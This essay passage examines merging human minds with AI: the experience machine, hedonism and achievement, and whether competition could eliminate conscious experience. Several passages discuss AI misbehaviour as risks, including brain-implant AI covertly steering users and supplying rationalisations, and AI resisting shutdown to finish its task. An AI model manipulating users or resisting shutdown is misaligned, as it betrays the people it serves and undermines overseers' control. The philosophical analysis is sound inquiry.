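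Asking the farmer for his reasons may not help. Lyreskog, Zohny and colleagues (2023) point out that an AI in a brain-computer interface could learn which choices its user makes and which explanations they find acceptable, then help supply a choice along with a satisfying reason for it. They also imagine a woman called Alice, whose implant detects signs of depression and stimulates her brain without telling her. She becomes happier but also shallower, and feels alienated from her new self. Alice at least notices the change, but she would have had no complaint if the implant had also made her like it.

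Before the merger, the farmer could write down what he cares about, then reread it each year. He could also spend a month disconnected before making any decision he can't reverse. If he stopped wanting to sell during that month, he would have good reason to suspect the AI's influence. If he still wanted to sell, he would have learned less, because a desire the AI has encouraged for two years may well outlast a month without it.

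### A duty of loyalty

Patients and clients can't easily check the work of doctors and lawyers, who therefore have a fiduciary duty to put the patient's or client's interests first. Bhattacharjee, Pilkington and Farahany (2025) propose the same duty for AI models that interpret brain activity and act on it. Users can't see how such a model reads their signals, and it could nudge a choice within milliseconds, before they noticed. The proposal covers consumer devices as well as implants, since some sleep headbands already monitor brain activity and respond to it with sound.

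A duty of loyalty would forbid the farmer's AI from steering him towards a seed company that paid its developer. A duty of care would require the developer to make sure the AI read his signals competently. A duty of confidentiality would stop the AI from telling his bank that he was worried about money. Bhattacharjee and colleagues want engineers to build these duties into the models, with legislation and outside oversight to back them up.

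The proposal is a good answer to the danger that a company will use an implant against its customer. It would be hard to enforce without detailed records of what the AI detected, what it did and why, because the customer might never suspect anything. It helps less against an AI that sincerely puts the farmer's interests first and concludes that he would be happier in a flat. Doctors owed their patients a duty of care long before courts required informed consent, and many made decisions without asking the patient. A law for brain-connected AI would similarly have to require the AI to leave decisions to the user, including some that it expects the user to regret.

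## Would it matter if experience were a small part of the merged mind?

A small share of experience would probably not matter in itself, because what a person feels doesn't depend on how much unconscious work happens alongside the feeling. But achievement, understanding and directing your own life may be good for you whether or not they feel good. If so, a contented passenger has still lost something. A longer-term danger is that once a society can do all its work without experience, competition may leave it no reason to keep any.

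Suppose a medical researcher merges with an AI after twenty years of work on malaria, and within a year the merged system has designed a working vaccine. She was conscious and comfortable all year, and spent most of it swimming and seeing friends. The AI did nearly all the thinking and, we can assume for now, experienced none of it.

### If only the quality of experience counts

Hedonists about well-being think that only pleasure and pain make a life go well or badly for the person living it. On this view, the researcher has lost nothing. If her experiences that year were worth 100 points and the AI had no experiences, the total is 100 no matter how much thinking the AI did.

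The best argument for this view is that a loss should make some difference to the person who suffers it, and the AI's unfelt work never made a moment of her year worse. She doesn't experience her liver breaking down toxins either, and few people would think her life richer if she did. If the merger also freed her from grant applications and back pain, a hedonist would say she is better off as a passenger than she was as a scientist.

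Hedonists can object to some comfortable lives. Being absorbed in a hard problem is a great pleasure, and a year of swimming may not replace it. If she misses the laboratory, that is a loss by the hedonist's own standard. But if she enjoys her new life as much as the old one, she has no hedonist reason to regret the change.

### If achievement, understanding and self-direction count

The researcher wanted to defeat malaria, and the joined system did it more or less without her. If she had supplied the key idea and left the AI to work through the chemistry, much of the achievement would still be hers. As it is, she belongs to the system that succeeded but can take little credit for its success. She may also be unable to say why the vaccine works. She could study it, but as with the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, people may have the result well before they have an explanation they can follow.

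Self-direction is easier to keep, since she needs only one decision to choose malaria over a disease with richer patients. If the AI had made that choice for her, she would have lost self-direction too, however pleased she was with the choice. Achievement and understanding depend more on the size of her share of the merged mind, because achievement requires her to contribute to the work and understanding requires her to follow it.

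Someone who values all of these things could still think the merger was worth it. Malaria kills hundreds of thousands of people a year, and it would be strange to delay a vaccine so that a particular scientist could earn the credit. They would only insist that she lost something valuable in the merger, which a hedonist denies.

### Nozick's experience machine

The philosopher Robert Nozick devised the best-known test of whether anything besides experience matters to how well a life goes. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* describes his imagined machine, which could give people any experience they wanted, such as writing a great poem or bringing about world peace. In his 1989 version, people enter for life and forget doing so. Everyone else can use a machine too, so nobody needs them outside. If life in the machine would feel better than ordinary life but still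 be worse for the person, how a life feels can't be all that matters.

Most people say they would refuse, but their answers change a great deal depending on how the question is asked. Philosophers long treated these refusals as a decisive objection to hedonism.

| Question | Chose reality, or refused the pill |
|---|---|
| Would you enter the machine? | 84% |
| Would you enter it? (shorter description, different study) | 71% |
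| You are already in the machine. Would you leave? | 13% |
| Should a stranger who has spent half his life in the machine choose reality? | about 45% |
| Would you take a pill that gave you pleasure but left your view of the world alone? | about 47% |

One explanation is status quo bias, an unreasonable preference for keeping things as they are. People want to stay where they are, even when they imagine that they are already in the machine. Many also ignore the rules of the thought experiment. About a third of those who refused to enter the machine in the first survey gave reasons such as the risk of a malfunction, although Nozick's machine works perfectly.

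The 13% figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, notes that it represents 3 of 24 people, compared with 66 of 79 in his own test of Nozick's question. Felipe De Brigard, who ran the smaller study, had also told those 24 people that their real lives would be worse than their lives in the machine. Leaving would also have meant losing all their existing relationships, so some may have stayed out of attachment to people rather than to the status quo.

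De Brigard (2025) still thinks that Nozick's argument fails. *Reality Doesn't Matter* points to people who find meaning and fulfilment in virtual worlds such as Second Life. But Second Life users meet real people there, so they give up less reality than someone in Nozick's machine.

One of Weijers's comparisons bears directly on the passenger claim. In 2011 he told students that a stranger in the machine "still made autonomous decisions", and 60% (75 of 124) thought the stranger should connect. The following year he told a new group that the stranger would only feel as if they were making decisions, and 55% thought the stranger should connect. Replacing real control with the feeling of control made little difference, and chance could easily explain the gap. Perhaps students don't value real control much, at least for strangers, or they missed a change of a few words. Weijers concludes that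 his least biased version of the question gives no strong evidence for or against hedonism.

A merged person also differs from someone in Nozick's experience machine, who only seems to write a poem or end a war. The researcher's vaccine and her friends are real. Someone who would never enter the machine could accept being in her position without contradiction, because all she has given up is doing most things herself.

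### Two lives that feel the same

A better test for the merger would keep the experiences the same and change only what the person does. The philosopher Roger Crisp compares two lives that feel identical. In one, a person freely chooses their path, writes a great novel and makes scientific discoveries. In the other, a machine supplies the same experiences. Hedonism implies that the lives are equally good for the people who live them, but most people probably think the first is better.

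Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer reply that the first life does more for other people, so we may be judging its moral worth instead of how good it is for the person. We can mostly avoid this problem in the malaria case by comparing a researcher who designs the vaccine with one who has exactly the same feelings while an AI designs it. The vaccine saves the same number of people in both cases. Anyone who still thinks the first researcher had the better life can't be basing that on the number of lives saved, though they may be giving her moral credit for saving them.

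Even someone who finds hedonism convincing has a reason to prefer the first life. Hedonism might be wrong, and if the two lives feel the same, she gives up no enjoyment by choosing real achievement. The same reasoning applies when she would have to give up some. Suppose the second researcher thinks there is a 20% chance that doing the work matters in itself, and that if it does, losing it is as bad as losing 30 points of enjoyment. The expected loss is 0.2 × 30, or 6 points, so she should be willing to give up as many as 6 points of enjoyment to keep doing some of the work. The numbers are invented, and philosophers disagree about whether enjoyment and achievement can be measured on the same scale, but she doesn't need to settle the dispute about hedonism before deciding to keep the work she can do with little loss of enjoyment.

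Status quo bias also makes it hard to judge a merger by asking people whether they like it. Unmerged people may refuse to merge, and merged people may refuse to go back, because they are used to the life they have.

### From a small share to none

In his 2004 paper "The Future of Human Evolution", Nick Bostrom describes how competition could remove experience altogether. People hand over activities they once did consciously to specialised modules that do them better. Those who hand over more get ahead, and if the modules have no experience, the winners end up with hardly any. McCluskey (2017), in *ems evolve*, describes the temptation as a series of trades. In each one, a person gives up a millionth of the features they care about and doubles the amount of the rest. Each trade seems worth making, but after a million of them, nothing the person cares about would be left.

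Bostrom returned to the idea ten years later in *Superintelligence*. According to *Superintelligence 18*, part of a reading-group guide to the book, artificial minds might lack consciousness if having it were not the most effective way to earn a living. If such minds replaced people, the Earth could have an advanced civilisation with nobody there to benefit, which Bostrom calls "a Disneyland with no children". He adds that evolution doesn't guarantee progress, and that good things that evolved under past conditions may not survive new ones.

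A small share of experience could shrink to nothing if experience uses resources without contributing enough to justify them. In a merger, the researcher needs food, sleep and time to make up her mind, and the AI may be able to find the next vaccine without her. A rival that ran the same AI without a person attached wouldn't have to meet those needs. Carlsmith (2025), in *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, compares consciousness to holidays. A demanding employer gives staff just enough time off to keep them productive, and would give none to workers who didn't need it.

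The speed of the change would depend on the size of the saving. Suppose systems without experience grow in number by a fraction s more than conscious ones in each round of copying. If the ratio of unconscious to conscious systems starts at r₀, then after n rounds it is

r = r₀(1 + s)ⁿ

The table shows how long unconscious systems would take to grow from one in a million to one in a hundred if each round of copying took a day.

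| Advantage per round | Rounds needed | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 14 | two weeks |
| 1% | about 930 | two and a half years |
| One billionth | about 9 billion | 25 million years |

If experience uses a lot of resources, it could disappear almost as soon as someone found a way to do without it. But people would have millions of years to respond if experience uses almost none, and other influences would probably matter far more.

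Hedonists have the most reason to worry about this. They can accept the AI doing nearly all the thinking, because the researcher's experience is as good as ever. But they also believe that her experience is the only thing in the merged system that is good in itself. Competition favors keeping experience only if it is useful, however much it is worth to the person having it, so the part that gives the system its value could also be the first to be removed.

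### Does experience do useful work?

Competition will preserve experience if its benefits outweigh the resources it uses. In *On the evolutionary cognitive pressure for experiential awareness*, Sritriratanarak and Garcia (2025) argue that something close to experience serves an essential function in animals. Early animals reacted automatically to danger. Mammals later evolved the ability to plan by imagining possible futures, but their brains used much of the same circuitry for imagining a threat as for seeing one. A mouse that imagined an owl and then fled would be worse off for having planned. Its brain therefore has to distinguish what is happening here and now from what it is only imagining, an ability they call experiential awareness.

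But an AI doesn't inherit a mouse's reflexes. Sritriratanarak and Garcia conclude that engineers could build machines of any level of intelligence without experiential awareness, which makes experience look easier to eliminate. They take no position on whether this awareness involves phenomenal consciousness. At most, they have explained why the researcher's brain needs this awareness to plan, which gives a competitor no reason to keep the brain.

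Carlsmith raises the more hopeful possibility that any intelligent agent able to model itself and the world is conscious. If so, competition could not remove consciousness without making agents less capable. He considers this an open question. Even if it is true, the surviving experience might belong entirely to machines, which would be little comfort to the researcher.

Competition also produces some things that people value. Millidge (2026), in *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values*, points out that plankton compete fiercely in a fairly uniform ocean, yet no single kind has driven out the rest. Among social animals, cooperation is a strong competitive strategy. He argues that affection helps animals form alliances and that anger helps them punish cheats. AIs might develop similar values if they had roughly equal power, dealt with each other repeatedly and remembered who had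 cheated. One way this could fail, he says, is that AIs clever enough to calculate exactly when cheating pays would not need a general rule against it.

This is a good reply to the fear that competition destroys all cooperation, but it does not show that experience would survive. Two trading programs could deal honestly with each other for a thousand years without being conscious, so neither would enjoy the benefits.

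### Protecting experience on purpose

People could also keep experience simply because they want it. Carlsmith distinguishes between the work, the values that direct it and what it is for. When parents hire a security guard to protect their children, the guard does the work, the parents' values direct it, and the children benefit without contributing anything. AIs could likewise do all the competing while the proceeds were spent according to human values. Like the children, the researcher would contribute nothing to the work, but the system would still exist for her sake.

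Hoel (2026), in *Qualiaphobic artificial neural networks (and why to build them)*, proposes making this division permanent by building AI that is as unlikely as possible to be conscious. One method is to make the AI more like a lookup table, which matches each input to a stored answer and has almost no internal activity for a theory of consciousness to apply to. Hoel argues that an AI with good reason to believe it had no conscious experience would have no selfish reason to resist being switched off or to replace humanity. In a merger with such an AI, experience would be a small part of the whole by design, and the rest would serve it.

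The proposal has a gap, because an AI doesn't need feelings to pursue a goal. A chess program plays to win without caring about its own welfare, and a more capable system might resist being switched off because that would stop it from finishing its task. Hoel accepts that a non-conscious AI could resist for unselfish reasons. An AI could accept that only conscious beings matter morally and still be indifferent to morality. Hoel's design might remove one of an AI's motives for pushing people aside, but engineers would still have to make the AI serve people.

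Governments could help by making it harder to profit from eliminating experience. McCluskey's main example of successful global coordination is the agreement to stop using CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. Such agreements need a shared view of what to protect, a way to measure it, and enforcement that is cheap compared with the gains from cheating. The first two would be hard to meet for experience, because there is no accepted test for it. Inspectors would also have to understand almost any software well enough to notice what its owner had removed.

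Enforcement doesn't have to be perfect, though. McCluskey suggests that society might tolerate violators until they made up 1% or 2% of the population and then suppress them, just as most laws keep crime at a tolerable level without ending it. He expects this to work only if dropping experience brings a small advantage, because with a large one the violators would be growing too fast to stop by the time they reached 1%.

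Carlsmith worries about competitors that want only to grow. Two sides in an arms race can agree to spend less because both would rather use the money for something else. A system that values growth for its own sake has nothing else it would rather do, so it would have no reason to accept such a bargain. Someone would have to stop people from building it or keep it from becoming powerful. He thinks the best futures would require a good deal of this control, but warns that authorities strong enough to impose it could become tyrannical or end growth and discovery.

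People might not try very hard to protect experience either. McCluskey compares the worry to the old fear that cameras steal souls, which people tend to forget once they find cameras useful. He takes this as evidence that what they feared losing was not very important to them. That evidence is weak, since people also neglect sleep and friends for work and regret it later. But someone who had lost the capacity for experience would be unable to regret anything, and so could not learn from the mistake in the usual way.

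### If the machine has experiences too

If the AI is conscious, most of the merged mind's thinking may be felt even if the researcher's share of it is tiny. The total value could then be far higher or lower than her 100 points. Shulman and Bostrom, in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, suggest that some digital minds could come close to Nozick's "utility monster", an imaginary being that gets vastly more well-being from resources than people do. If the AI's year was worth a million points, the researcher's experience would barely affect the total. If it was worth minus a million, developing the vaccine would have involved enormous suffering that she never noticed.

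A happy machine would not make up for the researcher's own losses unless she shared its experience. Someone who cares equally about all conscious beings might still prefer a world with many such machines to one without them. *Superintelligence 18* quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who asks people to look closely at what strange descendants enjoy and take pride in before disowning them. He points out that foragers often despised the ways of farmers, and farmers those of industrial society. His advice is sensible if the descendants are conscious, but Bostrom's empty society would contain no one whose point of view we could consider.

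### Being carried along or being left out

A reasonable argument supports Musk's hope that people could "go along for the ride". If AI becomes better than people at nearly all work, those who refuse to merge will lose the same influence that a passenger gives up. Carlsmith also expects human labour to become uncompetitive in the long run. A researcher's realistic options would then be to become a passenger or be left out, not to stay in control. The passenger at least shares in what the AI discovers and may still have some say in where it goes.

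But people may not need an implant to benefit from the work of AI companies. They can own shares in those companies, or their government can tax the companies and send out cheques. *Superintelligence 18* doubts Bostrom's suggestion that most people in such an economy would be poor, since even modest investments could support them if nobody stole their property or tricked them out of it. Both an investor and the merged researcher would need laws that protect people who no longer contribute anything, but the investor wouldn't need an implant to be protected by them.

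The fear of being left out can also push everyone into a race that leaves them no better off. Sparrow, in *Enhancement and obsolescence*, observes that cameras and computers are out of date within a few years, and asks what would happen if the same were true of brains. If each year's implant were 20% better than the last, someone with a five-year-old model would be competing against people whose implants were about two and a half times as good (1.2⁵ ≈ 2.5). Having merged to keep up, she would be behind again. Sparrow argues that, for some enhancements, it might be rational to prefer that nobody could have them. The researcher can't bring that about by refusing the implant, because her rivals could still buy it.
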